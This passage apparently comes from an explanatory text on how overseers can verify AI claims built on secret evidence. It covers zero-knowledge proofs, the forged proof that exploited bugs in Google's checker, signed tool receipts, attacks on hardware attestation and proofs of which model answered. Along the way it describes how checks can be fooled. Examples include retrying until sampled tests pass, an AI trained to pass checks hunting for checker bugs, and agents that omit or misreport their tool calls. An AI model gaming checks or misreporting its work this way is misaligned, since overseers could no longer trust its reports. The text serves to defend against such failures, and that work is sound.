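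The same idea works for computer programs. Instead of writing out the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, Frank Nelson Cole could today run a program that multiplies two secret numbers, checks that neither is 1, and publishes the product. He could then share a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone could check the proof and learn that Cole had two factors, but not what they were. Cryptographers call secret data that makes a claim true, such as Cole's factors, a witness.

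### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about code-breaking. The claim came from people rather than an AI, but outsiders were in the same position as an overseer who cannot see an AI's evidence.

Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems rely on elliptic curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break using Shor's algorithm. How large it would have to be depends on the circuit, the sequence of operations the computer performs. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported that they had two circuits that need far fewer resources. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needed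 up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in minutes, a nearly 20-fold reduction in qubits from earlier estimates.

The team did not want to publish the circuits, which could help attackers. But publishing only the numbers would have asked readers to take a frightening claim on trust. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, point out that the value of a cryptocurrency depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported estimate can itself do damage. The team therefore wrote a program that tests a secret circuit, and published a proof that both circuits had passed. The program works as follows:

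1. It computes a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint that fixes which circuit the proof is about, and publishes it.
2. It uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input, and stops with an error if any output is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if they exceed the published limits.

In the game with the alloys, the inspector's coin tosses kept the maker from knowing the questions in advance. Here the second step does this, because changing the circuit also changes the test inputs unpredictably. No verifier has to be present, so anyone can check the finished proof. To produce it, the team ran the program in SP1, a tool from Succinct that translates each step of a computation into mathematical relationships and proves that they all hold. The final proof relies on elliptic curves for its own security,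 so, as the team notes, someone with a large quantum computer could forge it.

The proof covers much less than the headline claim. Each circuit performs only one step of the attack, adding two points on an elliptic curve. For the smaller circuit, the proved limits are 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates and 17 million operations in total. The full attack needs 28 of these additions, each with table lookups that cost another 196,608 gates:

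28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

That is within the 90 million claimed, and any specialist can check the reasoning because this part of the method is public. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

### What 9,024 correct answers show

The program tests a sample of inputs, so a circuit that is occasionally wrong can pass. If the circuit gives wrong outputs for a fraction ε of all inputs, it passes every test with probability (1 − ε)⁹⁰²⁴.

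| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests | Average number of tries needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 10³⁹ | About 10³⁹ |
| 0.1% | About 0.012% | About 8,300 |
| 0.01% | About 41% | Between 2 and 3 |

Babbush and colleagues claim only that their circuits are right on at least 99% of inputs, and the first row supports that very strongly. The second row shows why the same test could not support a claim of 99.9%. Someone with a slightly faulty circuit can add a pair of operations that cancel each other out. The circuit then behaves as before, but its data has changed, so the program generates 9,024 new inputs. After about 8,300 such changes, on average, a circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs will pass, and a proof would not reveal the failed attempts.

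People have searched for lucky inputs in practice. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition to build more efficient circuits for the same step, with a test that also draws 9,024 inputs from each circuit's data. Of 400 successful submissions the researchers classified, 19 consisted mainly of a search for a luckier set of inputs. The leading circuit in late July 2026 passed every test. The researchers then ran a closely related version, with no detectable difference in error rate, on 100,000 fresh inputs, and it got 0.19% of them wrong. Without such a search, a circuit with that error rate would pass the test only about once in 31 million tries.

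Errors this rare hardly matter to a code-breaker, who can run the attack again if it fails. They would matter to the inspector if the maker used the same kind of proof to show that a stress calculation gives safe results under all loads. A design that fails under one load in a thousand could pass after a few thousand tries. The inspector should therefore make sure the maker can't retake the test, for example by supplying a random number after the maker has committed to the design.

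### A valid proof of an impossible circuit

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the security company produced a proof in April 2026 that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits.

| Proved upper limit | Google's low-gate circuit | Google's low-qubit circuit | Trail of Bits' circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
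| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The forged circuit really contained nearly 6 million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it. Trail of Bits had found bugs in Google's checking program. The program did not check that the secret circuit was in a valid format, so an operation with an invalid code could run while skipping the instruction that counted it. The program also let an operation write its output over its own input, which could erase data. Quantum circuits generally have to be reversible, so they can't simply erase data. Without that restriction, Trail of Bits could build the circuit from ordinary computer logic.

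The cryptography worked as intended, and the proof correctly showed that Google's program had accepted a secret input. But readers wanted to know whether a quantum circuit needing few resources existed, and the bugs let the program accept an input even if no such circuit did. A proof about a bug-free program has the same weakness when the specification leaves out part of what the user wanted. Zero knowledge makes such a fault harder to notice because the proof hides evidence of cheating along with the secret. Trail of Bits released the code that generates its circuit, so specialists could see how it exploited the bugs, but a dishonest prover would have published only the proof.

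Google patched the program, and the revised paper includes a note that the update fixes a bug that had undermined the proof's soundness. The paper's circuits had not changed, and Trail of Bits states that the bugs do not affect Google's scientific claims. Nobody had shown that Google used the bugs. But until the patch, readers could not distinguish an honest proof from a forged one without trusting the team, and the proof was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

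Part of the problem was that proving each step of a program takes a lot of computation. Trail of Bits thinks Google's programmers turned off some of the programming language's safety checks to save steps. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its checking program with good documentation. It concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. An AI trained to produce proofs that pass the check would have a reason to search for such bugs, just as it would for bugs in a proof assistant. An overseer should therefore insist that the checking program is public and that people with no stake in the claim have tried to make it accept a false claim.

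### What outsiders reproduced

Within about two months, Google's claim had support that did not depend on the proof. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) published the design and code of circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Like Google's, these circuits failed on a small fraction of random inputs, at a comparable rate.

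Schrottenloher matched the performance of Google's circuits but did not recover the circuits, which remain unpublished. Gidney (2026), a member of the Google team, compares the two sets of circuits in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. The details differ, but the key ideas are the same, and Schrottenloher found them by reading the team's earlier papers. One of those papers, published four months before the proof, explained how to multiply in less space for an unrelated algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points on an elliptic curve.

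By late July, more than 100 participants in the competition, working with AI agents, had produced a circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. It solved an easier version of the problem, in which one of the two points is known in advance. Long and colleagues adapted it to the version that Google's attack needs. The adapted circuit had 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still below Google's figures. They warn that different ways of counting make the comparison inexact, but small circuits of the kind Google described clearly exist.

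The episode supports the proof's conclusion but undermines the reason for using such a proof, which is to keep research secret. Gidney gives three reasons why these proofs do this poorly. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and the competition was a direct result of the paper. Knowing that a solution exists can also give a researcher most of the help they need. Finally, the announcement reveals whom to threaten for the secret. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

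Zero knowledge doesn't hide what the claim itself reveals, so none of this was a failure of zero knowledge. Some claims reveal more than others. If the bracket's maker proved that a new alloy passes every load test at half the weight, competitors would know what to look for. They would learn very little from a proof that one bracket's files record no cracks.

### When the check needs a physician or a laboratory

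Google's program could compute the right answer to each of its 9,024 tests, because adding points on a curve is arithmetic. Many conclusions that AI systems reach depend instead on an oracle, such as a person or a laboratory test. Chiesa and colleagues ask whether zero-knowledge proofs can cover those conclusions too, and give two examples.

In the first case, an AI reads an employee's medical records and drafts an assessment of whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that the assessment is sound but has no right to see the records. No program can determine whether it is sound, because that takes a physician's judgement about the records.

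In the second case, an AI designs a drug molecule, and a potential investor wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. That evidence comes from an assay, a laboratory test on a sample. To run its own assay, the investor would need a sample, which it could also use to work out the molecule's structure, the trade secret.

The medical records and the molecule's structure are the witnesses, and the physician and the assay are the oracles. The obvious check in both cases is to consult the oracle again, but that requires handing over the secret. The overseer could instead consult it about a small random sample of the evidence. This works for robust computations, where a few false answers can't change the result, but even one question about whether a particular molecule binds to its target reveals the molecule's whole structure.

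An overseer might accept a check that takes a lot of time and computation if it protected the secret. Chiesa and colleagues require only privacy and set no tight limit on the verifier's work. They prove that even then, no method works for every claim that depends on an oracle.

### The altered row

Their proof uses a table of random bits. Each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and a 0 means that the molecule passes. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test, so the witness is the name of a row that contains only zeros. This small version has eight molecules and three tests:

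| Molecule | Real results | Results the cheating prover uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| B | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| C | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| D | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| E | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| F | 1 1 0 | **0 0 0** |
| G | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| H | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

Anyone can search a table of eight rows, but with 100 tests the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and nobody could find a row of zeros by looking. To look up a result, a person has to name the molecule, just as an investor needs a sample to run an assay.

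Now suppose someone has invented a method that lets an honest prover convince the verifier without revealing the molecule. The argument against it compares two situations:

1. In the real table, no molecule passes every test, so the claim is false. A cheating prover picks a molecule at random, here F, and runs the honest prover's program. Whenever the program asks for one of F's results, the cheat supplies a 0.
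2. In an imagined second table, F really does pass every test and all the other results are the same. The claim is true, and an honest prover runs the same program with F's genuine results.

The program receives the same information in both situations, so it sends the verifier the same messages. But the verifier must reject the claim in the first situation and accept it in the second. The two tables differ only in row F, so the verifier can tell them apart only by looking up a result in that row. To catch the cheat reliably, it must therefore learn that the molecule is F, which is the honest prover's secret.

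The result also holds for a weaker kind of privacy, which lets the verifier learn part of the secret but not enough to work out any molecule that passes. For large tables, the chances of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and exposing such a molecule must add up to more than 36%, so at least one of them is above 12%. That is far too high for a security method.

The theorem shows that some claims can't have this kind of proof, but not that the medical or drug claims are among them. The test results in the theorem are as unpredictable as coin tosses, whereas real molecules with similar structures often behave alike. A method might use such regularities to prove a particular type of claim. But a company can't promise a general method for proving what its AI concluded from private data and outside sources unless the company changes something about the sources.

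### Why a second AI does not help

Chiesa and colleagues show that debate does not solve the privacy problem, even though a second AI can check what the overseer can't see. Debate does get around a different obstacle, which is that a single prover can't provide a quick check for every oracle-based claim.

Suppose both AIs receive the secret molecule. Debate has to work even when one debater is dishonest, and no rule of debate can stop that debater from telling the judge what the molecule is.

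Suppose instead that only the AI defending the claim receives the secret. Its opponent and the judge may share information, so the secret has to stay hidden even when they combine what they know. We can therefore treat them as one verifier that asks questions, consults the laboratory and reaches a verdict. The debate is then a conversation between one prover and one verifier, so the argument about the altered row applies again. If the opponent can reliably expose a false claim about the molecule, then in some cases it will learn the molecule when the claim is true.

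A maker that lets an opposing AI search its archive has to trust that AI, and whoever runs it, with everything in the archive. The debate experiments with hidden stories avoided this problem because both debaters had read the story and it wasn't confidential.

### An oracle that signs its answers

The cheating prover succeeded because the verifier could not tell a real test result from an invented one without repeating the test. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer uses a secret key to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message.

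Suppose the laboratory signs every result together with the question it answers, for example "molecule F, test 2: pass". The AI could give the investor all the signed results, and the investor could check them without running an assay. But the results name the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues keep them secret by adding a zero-knowledge proof:

1. The AI runs the agreed check on the secret molecule, sends the laboratory each question the check requires, and keeps the signed answers.
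2. It gives the investor a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a molecule and a set of answers for which the check succeeds and every signature is valid.
3. The investor verifies the proof using the laboratory's public key.

The second step no longer involves an oracle. It consists of checking signatures and following a fixed procedure, which are ordinary computations like the one in Google's program, so standard zero-knowledge methods can handle it. A prover that altered row F would need the laboratory's signature on results the laboratory never gave. The employer in the medical example could verify that a physician's signed judgements support the assessment, without seeing the judgements or the records.

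Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for any oracle and any check that consults it. They assume only, as is standard, that there are hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The verifier consults the oracle only once, to get the public key, and its work grows very slowly with the length of the check.

Signed answers also protect against a single falsified result in a batch of 1,000 brackets that must all pass, which random sampling would probably miss. If the rig signs its results and the check requires a signed pass for each bracket, the AI would have to forge a signature to falsify a result. No second AI has to argue the other side, and the inspector doesn't have to repeat any tests.

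### What the signer has to get right

The overseer now has to trust the signer, instead of the AI, to sign only genuine answers and keep its key safe. The signer also sees every question, so the AI's owner has to trust it with the secret. This is easier to accept when an outsider would see the information anyway. A physician who assesses an employee would normally see the records, and a drug company may already use an outside laboratory. But if the bracket's maker owns the test rig and holds its key, the maker can sign whatever it likes, and the proof is no more reliable than the maker's own claim.

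A badly framed claim can make a proof useless even if the signer is honest. For example, the claim "there are medical records that would lead a physician to judge the patient fit for work at heights" is true because plenty of people are fit, so the AI could prove it with somebody else's records. Chiesa and colleagues therefore include information in the public claim that identifies the confidential object. For an employee, this could be a fingerprint of the records that the clinic has signed.

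Repeated tests are another weakness. The theorem treats an oracle as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question, but repeated real tests can give different results. A weak bracket design might fail two load tests and pass a third, and the maker's AI could then use only the third signature. To prevent this, the rig would have to number its tests in sequence and sign the numbers, and the check would have to require every result in the series.

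A zero-knowledge proof would help the inspector more with some of the three grounds for calling the bracket safe than with others. The stress analysis is a computation, so the maker could prove that its solution balances the equations without revealing the bracket's shape. The proof would not show that the equations describe the real bracket. The confidential files are harder, because deciding whether a note describes a dangerous crack takes a person's judgement. An engineer with access would have to read the files and sign the answers, and someone would still have to confirm that the maker had handed over all 240 files.

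The test rig would have to sign its output. If that output is only the word "pass", a valid signature shows that the rig returned that word, but the inspector still doesn't know what load the rig applied.

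## Signed records and trusted hardware

A signed "pass" at least shows that the AI didn't make the word up. Signed records can do the same for files, web pages, photographs and the output of AI models. They combine a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file, with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. Some systems use a simpler method, a message authentication code, in which the same secret key makes and checks the code, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one.

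Signed records can establish provenance, meaning where data came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. A load reading for the bracket might start as a voltage in a sensor. The rig's software then converts the voltage to kilonewtons and saves the result in a file, and the AI rounds it. If each program signs what it passes on, the inspector can trace the figure back to the sensor.

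A signature shows that data came unchanged from its source, but not that the data is true or that it supports the conclusion. For example, a badly calibrated instrument produces wrong readings with valid signatures.

### A receipt for every tool call

A language model only requests a tool call. Other software, called the runtime, carries it out and returns the result. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses this division of labour to check the model. If a user asks whether Alice has sent any emails about a deadline, the system works as follows:

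1. The runtime searches the user's email and finds three messages.
2. It writes a receipt containing an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts such as the sender, and hashes of the request and the raw output. It signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees.
3. It gives the model the search results and the receipt's ID.
4. The model writes its answer, labels each factual claim and cites a receipt for it.
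5. A checking program looks up the receipts, verifies their signatures and compares them with the claims.
6. The user sees the answer with a trust level, from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

If the model reports five emails, the receipt contradicts it, and if the model cites a search that never took place, there is no receipt.

Basu adapted the labels from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. For the bracket, they might look like this:

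| Label | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "The rig returned a pass" | The receipt contains that result |
| Inference | "The bracket has a wide safety margin" | The readings behind the inference exist |
| Comparison | "It performed like last year's design" | The comparison is valid |
| Cited source | "The supplier's website lists this alloy" | The AI fetched that page |
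| Absence | "The search found no defect reports" | The search returned nothing |
| No support | "Brackets like this rarely fail" | Nothing, so it warns the user |

The check on an inference is much weaker than the check on an observation. The program can confirm that the load readings exist, but not that they imply a wide safety margin.

To test the system, Basu wrote 1,800 simulated answers in four languages and planted an error in 1,200 of them. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts, 87.6% of wrong counts and 82.3% of inferences presented as observations. Some agents make tool calls that the runtime can't detect and so can't write receipts for. For these agents, the system fetches every cited web page again, which caught 78.4% of invented addresses. The system wrongly flagged 4%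 of the answers without errors.

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their rates average 87%. At 87%, an answer without errors is about 7.5 times as likely to pass as one with a planted error. That ratio may not hold for the errors that agents make on their own. Comparing an answer with a receipt can catch a planted change from "3 emails" to "5 emails", but the coding agent that tested a plug-in with a stand-in program would have had a valid receipt for a test that really succeeded. The labels also depend on the model, which could present every inference as an observation.

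The published design also leaves the recorded count unsigned. Basu writes that altering the count would invalidate the signature, but the formula in the paper covers only the ID, the tool's name, the time and the two hashes. A checker would have to recount the results in the raw output to notice an altered count.

Receipts may be most useful to an overseer for finding what an AI left out. The runtime makes one for every call, whether or not the model mentions it. An AI that ran ten load tests and reported three passes would leave ten receipts. Receipts for only 180 files would contradict an AI's claim to have read 240. An inspector should therefore ask for the full list of receipts, not just those the AI cites.

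### Who holds the key

In Basu's design, the key belongs to the runtime, which the agent's operator controls. This protects operators from their own models, but it doesn't protect an inspector from the bracket's maker, because a maker that runs the AI can sign a receipt for a test that never took place. The signatures are message authentication codes, so the inspector could check them only with the maker's secret key. Both parties could then forge receipts, so neither could prove to a court which of them had written one.

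Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service that receives an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. In the protocol, Sello, the agent presents an access token containing the public encryption key of its owner, the person or company it acts for. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with hashes of the request and the result. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and posts it to a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The owner later uses the token to find the receipts. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond of computing.

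If an outside laboratory tested the bracket, its test rig could sign the result so that the maker's AI couldn't change a "fail" to a "pass". As with zero-knowledge proofs that rely on signed answers, this helps only if the maker doesn't control the rig's signing key.

Sello can't show that a set of receipts is complete. A log could return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Owners can reduce this risk by using several logs or by downloading a whole log and searching it themselves, but an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. There may be few participating services, because a service gains little by issuing receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The paper also compares Sello with seven similar systems and marks all seven as lacking signatures by the service. That seems too harsh on Signet, since Figuera describes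 the called server as signing its responses.

### Tying each claim to a passage

A genuine receipt can be attached to the wrong claim, just as research agents often report real numbers from the wrong experiment. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a receipt designed to prevent this. It records the claim's exact words and their place in the answer, the cited passage and its document version, and a hash of the ordered steps that led to the answer. A further hash covers all of these, so moving any part to another receipt produces a mismatch.

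In 1,280 trials, the researchers swapped parts between receipts, for example by attaching evidence from one run to a claim from another. The checker caught 1,275 of the swaps. When they moved claims, it caught 99%, compared with 18% for a citation and a separate log of the agent's steps.

Hu and colleagues treat whether evidence supports a claim as a separate question. In a smaller test, the checker rejected all 144 receipts they had tampered with. But a simple rule that judged support by shared words accepted all 16 claims they had written to fool it. They then compared this rule with a stricter one on 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged independently. The stricter rule also checks for conflicting numbers, names and statements.

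| Rule for judging support | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 89% | 32% | 2.7 |
| Shared words, with a check for conflicts | 85% | 7% | about 12 |

Every hash in a receipt would match even if the AI had cut a quotation short and left out the mention of a hairline crack. An inspector who hears that a receipt passed therefore needs to know whether a program checked only the hashes or also judged whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

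Each of the three designs also relies on someone's honesty:

| Receipt | Who has to be honest | What a valid receipt shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | The agent's operator | A tool returned this result | The tool's data, or the model's reasoning from it |
| Figuera | The service that received the request | The service recorded this request and result | The service's data, or actions that left no receipt |
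| Hu and colleagues | Whoever runs the recording software | This claim came from this run and cites this passage | Whether the passage is true and supports the claim |

### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Trusted hardware is an attempt to do without the operator's honesty. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer, usually with encrypted memory, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what software is running there. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describe the process, which in outline has four steps:

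1. The processor measures the software as it loads, in effect by hashing it.
2. It signs the measurement with a key derived from a secret in the machine.
3. The processor's manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine machine.
4. The person checking verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the software they expected.

AI models usually run on graphics processors, which produce a report of their own to accompany the main processor's.

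Trusted hardware could help a lot with hidden evidence. The maker and the inspector could agree on a program to review the confidential files, and the maker could run it on trusted hardware. The inspector would receive the verdict and an attestation without seeing the files. The runtime that signs tool receipts could also run there, so the operator could not forge them. But an attestation covers only the software, not the files it reads. If the maker loads only 180 of its 240 files, or includes a forged certificate, the agreed program will review incomplete or false evidence.

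### What the attacks mean for trust

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that attestations can be forged. Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe one of the best-known attacks in *TEE.fail* (2026). For under $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and could then sign reports for programs that ran without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer.

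In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost of parts for the attack device to $159. After one brief visit to install it, an attacker can do the rest through software, including making a virtual machine with a hidden backdoor pass as an approved one. The researchers list technicians, suppliers and governments with legal powers among those who could get physical access.

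Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope and expect the data centre's operator to guard the machines. That is reasonable for customers who trust the operator, but Chuang and colleagues point out that many people use this hardware precisely so that they don't have to. The inspector would be one of them if the maker ran the review program in its own building, since the maker would have both the strongest motive to forge the report and the physical access needed to do it.

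Other attacks don't require physical access to the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious software on the host computer can forge valid attestation reports on AMD's system, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD processors using software alone. A client can also verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

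Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with an update, but fixing the weakness in memory encryption that Chuang and colleagues exploited requires new hardware. Until that hardware is in use, it matters who has custody of the machine. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign the unique identifier of every processor they look after. Anyone checking an attestation would compare the signed identifier with the one in the attestation report, which takes about five milliseconds. This stops an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't help if the organisation itself tampers with the machine.

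*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a practitioner's review of the large cloud companies, explains why this is needed. Reports from Google Cloud's standard confidential virtual machines carried no signature linking them to Google's buildings, so the reviewer could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft and Amazon link their reports to their own clouds, but the review concludes that customers of all three companies still have to trust the operator. For the bracket, the inspector should therefore want the machine to be operated by someone with no stake in the result.

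### Showing which model answered

An AI's track record belongs to a particular model, which the provider may not always run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money, such as using a smaller model, using less precise arithmetic, dropping part of a long document, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. Customers can rarely detect occasional substitutions from the output alone.

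Suppose the inspector tested a model that calls 95% of safe brackets and 40% of unsafe ones safe. There is an even chance that the provider has since switched to a cheaper model, which also approves 95% of safe brackets but approves 80% of unsafe ones. Given that uncertainty, an unsafe bracket has a 60% chance of being approved, and the likelihood ratio for a "safe" answer falls from about 2.4 to 1.6. The answer raises the inspector's confidence that the bracket is safe from 80% to 86%, compared with 90% if the tested model had certainly written it. Proof that it did would restore those four percentage points, but could not raise the inspector's confidence above 90%, because the tested model also makes mistakes.

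One way to check is to run the model again on the same input and compare the outputs. Hosted models don't produce exactly the same output each time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which can change with the number of requests a computer processes together. *EigenAI* (2026) removes this variation, so running the same model on the same input gives exactly the same output. *DiFR* (2025) uses the same random numbers in both runs and allows for the variation that remains.

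Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, found that reproducibility varied 5.8-fold across nine models, and shows how much a series of successful replays can establish. If n replays all match, then with 95% confidence the share of requests on which a substitute would give itself away is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 59 replays, this is about 5%, by the same calculation as for randomly checking the parts of a long claim. Replay has a serious limitation for hidden evidence, because it requires the model's weights and the full input, and the inspector may have neither. Zhou also proves that in a chain of agents, one unverifiable agent breaks the verification of every agent after it.

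A cryptographic proof makes it unnecessary to rerun the model. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg describes a system that proves that a particular 32-billion-parameter model produced a given text from a given prompt. For 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about six cents. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system on a model with only 7 billion parameters.

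Sable's fast proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. An inspector who tested the original would therefore have to test the whole-number version separately. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the system for models whose weights are already public.

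Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights secret and has handled a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, its proof checks only one token, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a complete one. The cut could remove an important qualification, for example by turning "The bracket is safe below half the required load" into "The bracket is safe".

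Song's system is meant for closed models as companies run them, and it saves work by checking a random sample of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale substitution, which is probably the more tempting way to save money. Reducing the tolerated share of replaced tokens to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The main full demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that companies sell access to.

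None of these proofs shows that the model's answer is true. Song explicitly excludes the truth of results from outside tools, and Basu observes that a model can run its computation correctly and still give a false answer. If the named model reads a forged certificate and concludes that the bracket is safe, the proof will still be valid.

### Content credentials

The inspector may also receive photographs and scanned documents. These files can come with signed records called content credentials, most of which follow C2PA, a standard that technology and media companies developed. A camera or editing program records which device or software made the file and any edits it made, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record. Anyone can then check whether the file has changed since it was signed.

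Adoption is uneven. Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that can sign photographs, Google's Pixel 10 phones also sign them, and OpenAI has attached credentials to images that its models generate. But many websites remove the credentials from uploaded pictures, and screenshots don't preserve them. Because most honest pictures have no credential, a missing one is weak evidence of forgery. It would be stronger evidence if an inspector required signed photographs from everyone.

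Signing devices can also be faulty. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture made from an image with no credentials. The photographer had used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several images into one. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued, since nobody could tell from a signature alone whether the camera had taken the picture. Even when the camera works correctly, its signature doesn't show that it photographed the right bracket.

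Signed documents would have made the AOG Technics fraud much harder, because AOG could not have produced the signatures of the companies that supposedly issued its certificates, and buyers who checked would have found them missing. But if a titanium supplier recorded the wrong alloy and signed the record, the signature would be valid and the AI would quote the record correctly. The inspector would learn of the error only by having someone test the metal.

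## How institutions weigh claims whose sources stay secret

Judges and intelligence analysts often have to act on claims from people they will never meet, because police officers protect their informants and intelligence services protect their agents. Courts and intelligence services have therefore developed rules for deciding how much to trust a hidden source, and an overseer can try applying those rules to an AI.

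### An informant the judge never meets

American police usually need a warrant to search a home, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), two Houston officers had sworn that a "credible person" had given them reliable information that a house contained drugs. The US Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The officers also had to tell the judge how the informant knew about the drugs and why they considered the informant credible or the information reliable.

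The Court applied both requirements again in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969). An informant had told the FBI that William Spinelli was taking illegal bets on two telephone numbers, and agents had followed Spinelli to a flat with phones on those numbers. The Court saw nothing suspicious in a flat with two phones, and the FBI had not explained how the informant knew about the bets or why anyone should believe him. The Court added that a very detailed tip can make up for not explaining how the informant knew, because the detail suggests he relied on something better than rumour.

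An AI can meet one requirement and fail the other. A model with an excellent record on brackets may not have opened the files this time, and one that opened all 240 may have a poor record of judging what it reads. A track record is evidence of reliability, and receipts for tool calls are evidence of how the AI knows. The Court's remark about detail does not apply to language models. A human informant needs some effort to invent convincing detail, but a language model can produce any amount of it whether or not it has read anything, so only details that someone has checked should count.

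In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld a search warrant based on an anonymous letter and police work that confirmed some of its details. The writer told police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, that Lance and Sue Gates sold drugs, and predicted that Sue would drive to Florida on May 3 and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back full of drugs. Officers found that Lance had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for May 5. Federal agents watched him go to a motel room registered to his wife, then drive north with a woman the next morning. Because nobody knew who had written the letter, it could not on its own meet the existing two-part test, which required police to show that a source was reliable and how the source knew. The Court replaced that test with a judgement of all the circumstances together. Both factors still mattered, but strength in one could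 now make up for weakness in the other. Massachusetts, New York and Washington kept the older test under their own state constitutions.

The letter writer had also wrongly predicted that Sue would fly home. Justice Stevens emphasized this error in his dissent. The majority thought the correct predictions mattered more, because a stranger was unlikely to know the couple's travel plans.

A correct detail can be worthless as evidence of a source's reliability if anyone could have supplied it. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller reported that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him there, dressed as described and carrying a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the search unlawful, because anyone who walked past could have described his shirt. Similarly, an AI that correctly reports the part number on a bracket's label shows only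 that it can read the label.

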